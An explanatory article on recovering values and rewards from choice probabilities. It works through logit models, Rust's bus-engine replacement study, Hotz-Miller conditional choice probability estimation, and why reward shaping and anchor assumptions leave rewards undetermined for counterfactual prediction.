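# Recovering values from choice probabilities, and how fragile the result is

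## What does it mean to infer values from choices?

Inferring values from choices means working backwards from what people do to how much they want each option they had. Economists use the method to learn how commuters weigh travel time against cost, or what workers look for in a job. Computer scientists use it to give machines goals that nobody knows how to write down. Both need a model of how people choose, which turns a record of choices into a set of numbers representing values.

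Suppose a person faces the same two options many times and picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The logit model, a standard model of choice, calculates the difference in value by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies: ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A is worth 0.85 more to this person than B. The unit is the typical size of the chance influences on the person's choice, not money or happiness, so the number means little until one knows what those influences are.

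### Value plus shock

The logit model is one of a family that economists call random utility models. In these models, each option has a value, which the observer wants to know. On each occasion it also has a shock, a part of its appeal that the chooser knows and the observer does not. The chooser takes the option with the highest sum of value and shock, so the choice is random only from the observer's point of view. Suppose A is driving to work and B is taking the bus. Travel time and cost go into the values, while the shocks hold whatever the observer's records leave out, such as rain, a heavy bag or a friend on the 8.15. Even if driving has the higher value, the person takes the bus on mornings when the shocks favour it by more than the gap in value.

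To get from this story to a percentage, the observer has to assume how the shocks are distributed. The logit model assumes that they are independent draws from the extreme-value or Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose spread depends on a number σ. The probability of choosing option a then takes a simple form:

π(a) = exp(v(a)/σ) / Σ exp(v(b)/σ)

Here v(a) is the value of option a, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options b, including a. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula softmax. With two options, dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives ln(π(A)/π(B)) = (v(A) − v(B))/σ, which is the 0.85 above.

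The formula can hold even if each person's choice is deterministic. The psychologists who first built such models thought choice itself was probabilistic. The economist Daniel McFadden instead treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the probability to what the analyst doesn't observe. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) describes his set-up. The analyst draws a person at random from a population, records some attributes such as age and income, and sees one choice. The value is the taste common to everyone with those attributes, and the shock is that person's departure from it. Looking back in Access Magazine, McFadden described a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, which moves as the costs and other attributes of the options change.

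A frequency of 70% can therefore describe one person whose circumstances vary, or a hundred people of whom seventy always take A. Both cases give the same gap of 0.85 between the values of A and B. In the second case, that gap describes a representative taste that no member of the group need have, and B is the better option for thirty of them.

Choices cannot reveal the absolute level of the values or their scale, however many choices the observer records. Adding the same amount to both values changes no decision, so only the difference between them can be inferred. Multiplying the values and the shocks by the same factor also changes no decision, so the difference can be measured only relative to the size of the shocks. A person picks A 70% of the time if the gap is 85 cents and σ is one dollar, but also if the gap is $8.50 and σ is ten dollars. She may have a slight preference and steady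 circumstances, or a strong preference and very unsteady ones. For the same reason, someone who picks A 90% of the time, which implies a gap of 2.2σ, need not care about it more than someone who picks it 70% of the time, because her circumstances may just vary less.

Analysts usually deal with this by setting σ to 1 and reporting values in shock units. The shock's standard deviation is then 1.28, so one shock unit is a little less than one standard deviation. Converting shock units into dollars requires a fact from outside the choice data, such as a known price.

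### Choices that change what comes next

Many decisions also affect the situation in which the person will make the next one. The classic example comes from Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, and each month he decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Rust obtained ten years of his monthly records and asked which costs would make Zurcher's decisions the best ones available. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain still describe this problem as the field's standard test.

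The situation, or state s, is the mileage since the engine was last replaced. The actions a are to keep the engine and to replace it. Transitions are the rules for how one state leads to another. If Zurcher keeps the engine, next month's mileage is this month's plus whatever the bus drives, and if he replaces it, the count restarts from zero. The reward r(s,a) is the immediate payoff of an action, excluding the shock. Rewards here are negative costs. Keeping the engine incurs running costs that rise with mileage, including the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Replacing it incurs the price of a new engine plus the running costs at zero mileage.

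Zurcher cares about later months as well, though a little less than about this one. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next month's value. Adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what is expected to follow gives the choice-specific value:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · (expected V of the next state)

The state value V(s) is the value of being in state s before that month's shocks are known. Q replaces v in the logit formula, so the choice probability π(a|s), the chance that a person in state s chooses action a, depends on long-run values and not just immediate rewards.

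Without shocks, the model predicts that Zurcher will replace every engine at the same mileage. In fact, among the 37 buses of the 1975 model, he replaced engines at anywhere from 121,300 to 387,300 miles. A common fix is to compute the best rule and then add a random error to it. Rust rejected this as inconsistent, because it assumes that Zurcher solves a hard planning problem and then departs from the solution for no reason. Rust instead made the shocks part of the problem Zurcher solves. They represent things he observes and responds to sensibly, such as a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly, a component failure, or a lack of free service bays. The statistician doesn't observe these things, and sees only that two buses with the same mileage were treated differently.

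Zurcher also knows that there will be shocks in future months, so the value of a state includes their effect. With extreme-value shocks that average zero, V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). In the 70% example, if B is worth 0 and A is worth 0.85, the value of facing the choice is 1.20. This is more than the value of A alone because the chooser can take B when the shocks make it more attractive. Rust also assumed that, once Zurcher knows the mileage, one month's shocks don't help him predict the next month's. A test found strong evidence against this assumption for the newer buses, but not for the 1975 ones.

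The estimates for the 1975 buses show how much rewards and choice-specific values can differ. In Rust's preferred models, the chance of replacement is about 7% a month once an engine has passed 350,000 miles. Rust showed Zurcher several candidate curves, and Zurcher picked the ones from these models as closest to his own practice. By the logit formula, keeping such an engine is worth ln(0.93/0.07) = 2.6 shock units more than replacing it. The gap in immediate reward is much larger, at 9.9 units, because replacement costs 10.1 units and the worn engine adds only about 0.2 units to that month's running costs. The 7.3-unit difference between the two gaps is the discounted future benefit of having a new engine.

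According to the company's accounts, replacing an engine on these buses cost $7,513. The model's estimate of that cost is 10.1 shock units, so one unit is worth about $750. Replacing the old engine therefore costs roughly $7,500, saves $120 this month and brings future benefits worth about $5,500. In an ordinary month Zurcher is better off by about $1,900 if he keeps the engine, and he replaces it when the shocks favor replacement by more than that. These figures are rough, because the estimate of 10.1 has a standard error of 1.6, which alone allows a shock unit to be worth anywhere from about $640 to $890.

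The cost estimates also depend on how far ahead we assume Zurcher looked. Rust set the discount factor β at 0.9999, close to no discounting. He then estimated the model again with β at zero, as if Zurcher thought only of the current month. Such a manager would replace an engine only when this month's running costs came near the price of a new one, so running costs must climb steeply to explain the same replacements. The estimated increase in monthly running costs per 5,000 miles goes from $1.70 to about $70. For the 1975 buses, the short-sighted model fits the choices almost as well, and a statistical test just fails to reject it at the usual 5% level. The test does reject it on the pooled records of 104 buses, and Rust thought the implied running costs implausible anyway. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a later replication that resolved discrepancies in the data files, reports modestly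 different estimates and essentially the same test results.

The psychologists Louis Thurstone, in 1927, and Duncan Luce, in 1959, formulated the early models of probabilistic choice. Other researchers had already used logit models when McFadden derived the formula in 1974 from an economic theory of how a population chooses, work that won him a Nobel prize in 2000. Rust extended it to sequences of decisions in 1987. His method had to solve Zurcher's whole planning problem again for every set of costs it tried, and each trial took about four minutes on an IBM PC. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed that choice probabilities determine the differences between choice-specific values. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), this result spares the analyst those repeated solutions. Computer scientists came to the problem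 separately. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, partly to model how humans and animals learn and partly to obtain rewards for artificial agents. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

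A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs, and developers train it on human choices between pairs of outputs. They then train the system to earn high scores, so any error in inferring values from those choices becomes part of the goal that the system learns to pursue.

### Two readings of the randomness

Much of the work in inverse reinforcement learning derives the logit formula without hidden shocks, by assuming that the agent likes to mix its actions. Entropy, H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), measures this mixing. It is zero for an agent that always takes the same action and largest for one that takes all its actions equally often. The agent chooses its probabilities π(a) to maximise expected value plus σ times entropy.

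In the 70% example, B is worth 0, A is worth 0.85 and σ is 1. An agent that always takes A scores 0.85, with nothing for entropy. An agent that splits its choices evenly gets 0.42 in expected value and 0.69 in entropy, for a total of 1.12 (added before rounding). Choosing A 70% of the time gives 0.59 plus 0.61, or 1.20, and no other mix scores higher. The general result, which can be derived with calculus, is that the best mix follows the logit formula, where ln π(a) equals the option's value divided by σ, plus a constant that is the same for every option.

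The total of 1.20 is also the state value in the shock model. Rawat and Rust explain that the two match because the chooser in the shock model tends to take an option when its shock is favourable, and the average shock on the options she takes is exactly σ times the entropy, here 0.61. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the match for sequences of decisions. When the shocks average zero and the entropy weight equals their scale, the same rewards and discount factor give the same Q, choice probabilities and distribution of observable histories in both models, so a larger sample of choices cannot help to decide between them.

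Other information can help distinguish the two readings. Some programs act with an entropy bonus that their designers added to keep them exploring, so the second reading is true of them. It is harder to believe of people. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behaviour, whereas Rust could name the kinds of things Zurcher knew that the records omitted. One argument does give entropy a role in human choice. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that people who must make an effort to learn about their options can end up choosing by the logit formula, with entropy measuring that effort. Their result covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would require a model of how beliefs change from one choice to the next.

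On another reading, which Rust rejected, departures from the best option are mistakes. An early inverse reinforcement learning method, published by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007, treats them this way while using the same softmax form for the probabilities. For a single choice the inferred gap is again 0.85, but its practical meaning changes. If option B were removed, the person would get A every time. If the 30% reflects shocks or a taste for mixing, she would lose 0.36 units per choice, the difference between 1.20 and 0.85. If it reflects mistakes, she has been getting 0.59 units on average, and removing B would leave her 0.25 units better off per choice.

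## How do choice probabilities reveal value differences?

Under the logit model, a 70/30 split between two options converts into a value gap of 0.85. Hotz and Miller proved that a conversion of this kind exists for any number of options, for a very wide range of shock distributions, and for choices that affect the future. The conversion gives differences between choice-specific values Q(s,a), not between immediate rewards, but the result also gave economists a way to estimate the rewards themselves with little computation.

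### The proposition and its assumptions

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, consider a person who picks one of J actions in every period to maximise the expected sum of her payoffs. They show in Proposition 1 that in any situation the map from value differences to choice probabilities is invertible. The J probabilities sum to one, so only J − 1 of them are free, and J values likewise have only J − 1 independent differences. No two sets of differences produce the same probabilities.

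The proposition requires the shocks to be additive, meaning that the payoff of an action is r(s,a) plus a shock ε(a). Under this assumption, rain can make the bus less attractive by some amount on a particular morning, but it can't change how much the commuter minds each extra minute of travel. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that Kristensen, Nesheim and de Paula later weakened this condition. The shocks can enter the payoffs in any way, and a one-to-one map still exists as long as the resulting payoffs can take any combination of values.

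The shocks must also be independent over time, given the state. Once we know this month's state and action, this month's shocks don't help predict next month's state or shocks. Each state and action then has a single Q, regardless of the shocks. If some buses had a lasting defect missing from the records, a bus with the defect and one without it would have different Qs at the same mileage, and the replacement frequency at that mileage would be an average over both kinds of bus.

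Finally, the shocks must have a known continuous distribution with full support. "Known" means the analyst picks the distribution before looking at the choices. Continuity rules out ties. Full support means that shocks of any size can occur, so every action has some chance of being taken. If the shocks to two options could never differ by more than 1, the person would take the better option every time whether the value gap was 2 or 5, and nobody could use her choices to tell which gap was the true one.

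Norets and Takahashi (2013) proved in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities* that if additive shocks have a density, any choice probabilities can be generated by some set of values. If the shocks also have full support, this holds only for probabilities that are positive for every action. The result is convenient for estimation because a frequency from a small sample always corresponds to some set of values. But it also means that frequencies in a single situation can never be evidence against the model. Such evidence requires something more, such as restrictions on how values vary between situations.

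### Why only one set of values fits

With two actions, the person takes A when the shock to B minus the shock to A is less than the gap Q(s,A) − Q(s,B). Increasing the gap always adds cases in which she takes A, so the probability of A always rises with the gap, and each probability corresponds to exactly one gap.

A similar argument covers any number of actions. Suppose two sets of values with different gaps gave the same probabilities, and imagine changing from one set to the other. Some actions gain more than the rest, and we call those with the largest gain the winners. Whenever the person would have taken a winner before the change, she still takes a winner, because no other action has gained as much. Full support also guarantees a positive probability that another action was ahead by so little that a winner now overtakes it. The winners' combined probability therefore rises, which contradicts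 the assumption that the probabilities stayed the same.

Economists usually make the argument using the state value V, the average payoff of the best available action, including the shock. If Q(s,a) rises by a cent, the person gains a cent when she takes a and nothing otherwise. The slope of V with respect to Q(s,a) is therefore π(a|s), a result that *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) calls the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem. V is also convex, meaning it curves upwards, and under full support it curves in every direction that changes the gaps between action values. Each set of choice probabilities therefore occurs at only one set of gaps.

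Convexity also gives a way to compute the value differences. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains that they are slopes of a second convex function, which takes probabilities as its input, and that analysts of dynamic choice can find them by solving a linear program. In the logit case, this second function is negative entropy, so the logit formula also describes an agent that likes to mix its actions. *How McFadden Met Rockafellar and Learned to Do More With Less* (2020) gives the exact conditions under which the map and its inverse are both single-valued, and shows that both are then continuous. A small enough error in the probabilities therefore causes only a small error in the values, but continuity alone doesn't determine how small the error in the probabilities must be.

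Hotz and Miller's own proof uses derivatives. They show that the matrix of derivatives is invertible everywhere, which makes the map one-to-one near any point, and then extend this to the whole space. The extension, as printed, relies on a stronger claim than the mean value theorem supports, but the proposition still holds because the convexity argument proves it without that step.

### The logit case

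Extreme-value shocks make the inversion a matter of taking logarithms. The step that gave 0.85 for two options works for any pair of actions a and a', because the logit formula has the same denominator for every action in a given state. With σ set to 1, as it is from here on,

ln π(a|s) − ln π(a'|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a')

Suppose a commuter drives on 60% of mornings, takes the bus on 30% and cycles on 10%. The bus is worth ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 less to her than driving, and cycling is worth ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 less. If driving has a value of 0, the exponentials of the three values are 1, 1/2 and 1/6. These add up to 5/3, and dividing each by 5/3 returns the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

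In the logit model, the gap in value between driving and the bus depends only on how often she takes each. Under most other distributions, it would also depend on how often she cycles, and with three or more actions there is often no formula for the gaps, so a computer has to search for them.

### The average shock on a chosen action

Since V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,b)) when the shocks average zero, the logit formula can be written as π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms gives

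V(s) = Q(s,a) − ln π(a|s)

The equation holds for every action in the state, including the ones the person rarely takes. For the commuter, again with driving set to 0:

| Action | Probability | Q | −ln π | V = Q − ln π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0.6 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Bus | 0.3 | −0.69 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Cycle | 0.1 | −1.79 | 2.30 | 0.51 |

The term −ln π(a|s) is the average shock to an action when the person takes it. The shock to cycling averages zero over all mornings, but it averages 2.30 on the mornings she cycles, because she cycles only when something strongly favours it. A much smaller shock is enough for her to drive, so the shock to driving averages only 0.51 on the days she drives.

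The formula is this simple because, with extreme-value shocks, the chosen action's total of value and shock has the same distribution whichever action is chosen. She therefore gets 0.51 on average from the morning's choice whether she drives, takes the bus or cycles, and the average shock to the chosen action is 0.51 minus that action's own value. Hotz and Miller write the term as γ − ln π, where γ is Euler's constant, 0.577, because their shocks average γ instead of zero.

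For other distributions, a different function of the choice probabilities replaces −ln π. Hao and Kasahara (2024), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, restate Arcidiacono and Miller's theorem that, for every action, V(s) equals Q(s,a) plus a correction that depends only on the choice probabilities in that state.

### Estimating rewards from observed behaviour

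Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. To separate the two, the analyst has to work out how well the person can expect to do later, which depends on how she will behave later. Rust predicted that behavior by solving Harold Zurcher's planning problem. Hotz and Miller observed that the analyst can instead estimate it from the choice frequencies in later situations. Their method is called the conditional choice probability (CCP) estimator.

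A toy version of the bus problem is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose engines are either new or worn. If Zurcher keeps an engine, it will be worn next month, and if he replaces it, he will have a new one. Keeping a new engine costs nothing, keeping a worn one costs c, and replacing either costs R. The discount factor β is 0.9. In the records, he replaces 2% of new engines and 20% of worn ones.

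Replacement has the same Q in both states, since it costs R and leads to a new engine either way. Applying V(s) = Q(s,a) − ln π(a|s) to replacement in each state and subtracting, Q drops out:

V(new) − V(worn) = ln 0.20 − ln 0.02 = 2.30

A new engine is worth 2.30 shock units more than a worn one, which we know before finding either cost, R or c. Discounted by a month, this advantage is 2.07. The log-odds of keeping a new engine, ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, equal R − 2.07, so R is about 6.0. The log-odds of keeping a worn one, ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, equal R − c − 2.07, so c is about 2.5. We found both costs without working out Zurcher's best policy.

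Real applications have many more states. For each one, the analyst first records how often people took each action and which states followed. If a state has few observations, she can average over similar states.

She then computes the continuation values. The value of a state is an average, over the actions people take there, of the reward, the average shock and the discounted value of the next state:

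V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · [r(s,a) − ln π(a|s) + β · (expected V of the next state)]

Solving a planning problem normally involves finding the best action in every state, which makes the equations nonlinear. Here the analyst uses the observed frequencies instead of searching for the best action. Given these frequencies and the transitions, the equations are linear, with one equation and one unknown V for each state.

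The rewards in these equations still contain unknown parameters, but if the rewards are linear in them, the equations can be solved in pieces before the parameters are known. In the bus problem, the first piece is the expected discounted number of replacements from each state onwards, to be multiplied by the replacement cost. The second is the expected discounted mileage on the engines Zurcher keeps, to be multiplied by the running cost per mile. The third is the discounted sum of average shocks, which contains no unknown cost. For a model with K reward parameters, Rawat and Rust count K + 1 sets of linear equations, each solved once.

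Fitting the parameters is then no harder than an ordinary logit regression, because every Q is a known combination of the parameters plus a known correction. The analyst can choose the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. Or, as the lecture notes *Hotz-Miller approach* suggest, she can convert the choice frequencies in each state into a value difference and choose the parameters whose predicted differences are closest to those. Either way, she must restrict the rewards, for example by using a formula with few parameters or by taking the reward of an anchor action as known.

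Some problems don't need the linear equations. In the toy example, replacement erased the effect of earlier choices, so the comparison ended after one month. An irreversible action can also end the comparison early. Hao and Kasahara show that in many other models, the analyst can weight future choices so that the consequences of two actions cancel after two periods.

### Simulating the future instead

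When there are too many possible futures to add up, the analyst can sample them. In *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994) start from a state and an action, draw the next state from the estimated transitions, draw an action there from the estimated choice probabilities, and repeat. Adding up the discounted rewards and average shocks along the path gives an estimate of Q(s,a), and averaging over several paths makes it more precise. The paths depend on the observed frequencies and not on the reward parameters, so the analyst can draw them once and reuse them for every set of parameters she tries. The paper also extends the inversion result, which Hotz and Miller had stated for a finite lifetime, to problems with no end date. The original proof still applies because it deals with one state at a time.

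To test the simulation estimator, Hotz and colleagues generated artificial data from Rust's bus model with known costs. In the version closest to Rust's estimates, the true replacement cost was 8.0 shock units. With samples of 10,000 bus-months, maximum likelihood (Rust's approach) gave 8.04 on average and the simulation estimator gave 6.51. With 50,000 bus-months, the simulation estimator's average improved to 7.58. The error came from the estimated log-odds rather than the simulated futures. When the researchers computed the log-odds from the true replacement probabilities and changed nothing else, the average at the smaller sample size was 7.97. The log-odds were hard to estimate for low-mileage buses, whose chance of replacement started at about 0.03% a month. Many mileage categories had no replacements at all, so their log-odds were undefined and the researchers had to leave them out.

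### The cost compared with Rust's method

Rust's method is called the nested fixed-point algorithm because the loop that solves the planning problem sits inside the loop that tries different reward parameters. Rawat and Rust estimate that the number of operations in one step of the inner loop grows roughly with the cube of the number of states. Solving one set of the CCP estimator's linear equations takes about the same amount of computation. If the outer loop tries 200 sets of costs and the inner loop needs five steps for each, Rust's method needs 1,000 of these calculations, while the CCP estimator needs three for a bus model with two cost parameters. A modern computer can manage either with 90 mileage categories, but the difference matters a great deal with 10,000 states, when each calculation takes about a trillion operations.

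This shortcut loses some precision because errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the rewards. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed a compromise in which the analyst uses the fitted rewards to compute new choice probabilities, replaces the raw frequencies with them, and fits again. Rawat and Rust report that if repeating these steps converges, it gives the same estimate as the nested fixed-point method applied to the choice data, with fewer solution steps.

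The CCP estimator also needs more complete data. A researcher who solves the planning problem can, in principle, use records covering only the first few years of people's lives, because the model predicts their later behaviour. Hotz and Miller's estimator needs data on that later behaviour. In practice, researchers use the behaviour of older people in the sample in place of younger people's future behaviour, which assumes that the generations don't differ and that conditions stay the same.

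An economist using this estimator still has to solve some planning problems. To predict how Zurcher would respond if engine prices doubled, she usually has to compute his new best policy, because the old frequencies may no longer describe his behaviour. But she only has to do this once for each question, not once for every set of costs she tries.

### Contraception and sterilisation

Hotz and Miller tried the estimator on couples' choice of contraception, a decision with serious long-term consequences. Their data came from the US National Fertility Survey, which interviewed white married couples in 1970 and again around the start of 1976 and collected monthly records of their contraceptive use. The sample had 2,088 couples and 10,257 couple-years. Each year a couple could use no contraception, use a temporary method such as the pill, or have one partner sterilised. In an average year, 18%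 of the couples still at risk of pregnancy used nothing, 74% used a temporary method and 8% chose sterilisation.

In the model, couples weigh the satisfaction they get from children against the cost of raising them, knowing that temporary contraceptive methods sometimes fail. A couple's state includes both partners' ages and education and the age of every child. This creates so many possible states that Hotz and Miller judged maximum likelihood would require too much computation. Because sterilisation is permanent, they could treat it like replacement in the toy example, and needed only the following year's choice probabilities to value the other two actions.

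The logit formula converts the fitted probabilities into differences in value. The model predicts that just after the birth of a first child, 3% of couples use no contraception, 85% use a temporary method and 12% choose sterilisation. A temporary method is therefore worth ln(85/3) = 3.3 shock units more than no contraception. By the time the child is five, the predicted shares are 8%, 82% and 10%. The gap has shrunk to 2.3, which means couples have become more willing to risk a second pregnancy.

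The estimates also separate immediate payoffs from expected consequences. As wives get older, the payoffs shift towards methods that make pregnancy less likely. Yet the model predicts that, other things being equal, couples go without contraception more often as the wife ages. Fertility declines with age, so going without contraception becomes less risky, and this effect outweighs the change in payoffs. Reading the choice frequencies as a direct measure of immediate payoffs would therefore get the direction of the change wrong.

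Hotz and Miller tried to explain these values by specific costs and benefits of children, but a statistical test rejected all three versions of the reward function they fitted. The simplest version assumed that a child brings the same satisfaction and costs the same at every age. The most flexible let both vary, and was rejected with a p-value of 0.0034. The estimated spending per child was also implausibly low. In the most flexible version, the estimated discount factor was 0.65 with a standard error of 0.68, which is consistent both with couples ignoring the future and with their caring about it as much as the present.

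The inversion can fit any frequencies, so this result doesn't count against it. The test rejected the extra assumptions about rewards, some of which earlier researchers had also made to keep the computation for maximum likelihood manageable. Hotz and Miller tried several other versions of the reward function, but none passed.

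## How are rewards recovered from value differences, and what stays undetermined?

Choice frequencies give differences in Q, and the difference between an action a and another action a0 has two parts, one immediate and one in the future:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a0) = [r(s,a) − r(s,a0)] + β(E[V(s')|s,a] − E[V(s')|s,a0])

Here s' is the next state, and E[V(s')|s,a] is its average value when the person takes action a in state s.

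In this version of the two-state bus problem, engines have low or high wear instead of being new or worn. As before, replacing an engine leads to low wear next month and keeping it leads to high wear, whatever its current wear. The discount factor β is still 0.9, but the manager now replaces 10% of low-wear engines and 40% of high-wear ones. By the log-odds formula, keeping a low-wear engine is worth ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 units more than replacing it, and keeping a high-wear engine is worth ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 more.

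As with Zurcher's old engines, the gaps in immediate reward are larger than this if the manager plans ahead and would rather have a low-wear engine next month. How much larger depends on how much worse a worn engine is for him, which we can't work out from the frequencies alone.

### Different rewards, same choices

Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

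r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,a]

This doesn't change the person's choices. Each period she gains Φ for her current state and loses the discounted Φ expected next period. On average, each loss cancels the next period's gain, so the sum leaves only Φ of her starting state, which her decisions can't affect.

The formal proof is as short. If Q and V are the values under r, then the values under r' are Q(s,a) + Φ(s) and V(s) + Φ(s), because

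r'(s,a) + βE[V(s') + Φ(s')|s,a] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

The change adds the same amount to the value of every action in state s, so the differences between those values stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities. This holds for any distribution of additive shocks. Computer scientists call the change potential-based reward shaping, a term from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues.

The converse also holds. If two rewards produce the same choice probabilities with the same transitions and discount factor, they differ by a shaping term. In the logit model, V(s) = Q(s,a) − ln π(a|s), and writing out Q gives

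r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s')|s,a]

Subtracting this equation for one reward from the same equation for the other cancels the ln π terms and leaves a shaping term in which Φ is the difference between the two state values. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, who stated it for agents whose objective includes an entropy bonus. Cao and colleagues also proved that any function of the state can serve as V in this equation, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward. Behaviour in a single environment therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. The engine problem has four rewards and only two independent frequencies, so two numbers remain free.

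The simplest choice is to set V to zero everywhere, which gives r(s,a) = ln π(a|s). For the engine manager, the rewards of keeping and replacing are then −0.11 and −2.30 at low wear, and −0.51 and −0.92 at high wear. A manager with these rewards would behave exactly like the real one, but he would have no reason to plan, because every state is worth the same to him. Setting V to zero fits any behaviour in which every action has a positive probability, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rewards are right. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a person who is short-sighted in this way.

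### Recovery with an anchor action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Call this anchor action a0 and set its reward to 0. Its choice-specific value is then entirely future value, Q(s,a0) = βE[V(s')|s,a0]. Substituting this into V(s) = Q(s,a0) − ln π(a0|s) gives

V(s) = −ln π(a0|s) + βE[V(s')|s,a0]

The analyst can estimate everything in this equation except V. There is one linear equation per state, and with β below 1 the system has exactly one solution. The other rewards follow from the equation for the value difference:

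r(s,a) = ln[π(a|s)/π(a0|s)] + β(E[V(s')|s,a0] − E[V(s')|s,a])

In the engine problem, let replacing be the anchor. It always leads to low wear, so

V(low) = −ln 0.1 + 0.9 V(low), which gives V(low) = 23.03

V(high) = −ln 0.4 + 0.9 × 23.03 = 21.64

Low wear is worth 1.39 more than high wear, or 1.25 after discounting. Keeping an engine loses this future value, so the analyst adds 1.25 back to the value differences to recover the rewards. The reward of keeping is 2.20 + 1.25 = 3.44 at low wear and 0.41 + 1.25 = 1.65 at high wear (sums calculated before rounding). These rewards are positive because they are measured relative to replacing, so they include the price of the new engine the manager didn't buy.

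Magnac and Thesmar used a two-period model to work out which assumptions such a calculation needs. The analyst must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference action. Exactly one set of rewards then fits the choices, but under different assumptions another set fits equally well. For example, a discount factor of zero, combined with different rewards, can always explain the choices of a person who plans ahead.

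Some extra assumptions can help pin down the discount factor, β. Suppose the analyst has reason to believe that an action has the same current advantage in two situations but leads to different futures. Any difference in how often people take it must then come from the future, and Magnac and Thesmar show that this gives a linear equation for β. The anchor can also be an assumption that some known mix of actions has an average reward of zero in every state, as in a recent result by van der Laan and colleagues that Rawat and Rust mention.

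### What a wrong anchor does

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right when the aim is to describe choices in the present environment, because any anchor fits those choices. Rawat and Rust's warning matters when someone uses the rewards to predict what people will do if the environment changes.

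Some errors in the anchor matter little. If the true reward for replacing an engine is −5 in both states, all the recovered rewards, including those for keeping it, are 5 units too high. Subtracting 5 from every reward changes no choice, even with different transitions.

The problem is worse if the error varies between states. Suppose a worn engine is harder to remove, so the true reward of replacing is 0 at low wear and −1 at high wear. The true rewards of keeping are then 4.34 and 1.55. An analyst who assumes that replacing always has a reward of 0 still gets 3.44 and 1.65 for keeping. The two sets of rewards differ by a shaping term with Φ(low) = 0 and Φ(high) = −1, so both reproduce the manager's behaviour exactly.

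The recovered 3.44 still measures the advantage of keeping a low-wear engine now and replacing it next month over replacing it in both months. With the true rewards, this is 4.34 − 0.9 = 3.44. It is a mistake to read the number as the reward of a single month. Magnac and Thesmar proved that choices always identify comparisons of this type, given β and the shock distribution.

The table gives the predicted shares of low-wear and high-wear engines that the manager replaces in the present environment and after each of two possible changes. In one, replacing an engine earns an extra unit of reward. In the other, the engines are sturdier, so a low-wear engine that he keeps still has low wear the next month half the time.

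| Environment | True rewards | Replacing wrongly set to 0 | r = ln π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10%, 40% | 10%, 40% | 10%, 40% |
| Replacing earns 1 unit more | 19%, 59% | 19%, 59% | 19%, 59% |
| Sturdier engines | 6%, 62% | 7%, 54% | 10%, 40% |

All three sets of rewards give the right answer for the extra unit. The bonus adds the same amount to each set, so the sets still differ only by a shaping term, which doesn't affect choices.

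The predictions diverge when the engines are sturdier. The shaping term contains the average Φ of the next state, calculated with the old transitions. That average is wrong under the new transitions, so the term no longer cancels. The reward ln π does worst because it makes every state worth zero whatever the transitions are. An analyst who used it would predict that the manager never responds to better engines.

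### Which predictions survive

Economists call a prediction for a changed environment a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derived the conditions under which every reward that fits the observed choices gives the same counterfactual behaviour. An analyst can check these conditions using transition data, without knowing the true rewards.

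Predictions remain valid if the change adds to the rewards an amount that the analyst specifies in advance, like the extra unit for replacing. They also remain valid if the change removes an action, at least when no states disappear with it, because the shaping terms still cancel among the remaining actions. Most other predictions may be wrong. They are generally unreliable when transitions change or when one group is given the rewards of another, for instance by assuming that firms in one market face the entry costs of firms elsewhere.

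Percentage changes are a particular problem because their size depends on the level of the reward. Suppose replacing an engine costs the manager 5 units at any wear, and the city offers to pay half. With this subsidy of 2.5 units, he would replace 42% of low-wear engines and 81% of high-wear ones. An analyst who set the reward of replacing to 0 would calculate a subsidy of 0 and predict no change. A constant error in the anchor, which did not affect the earlier predictions, makes this one wrong.

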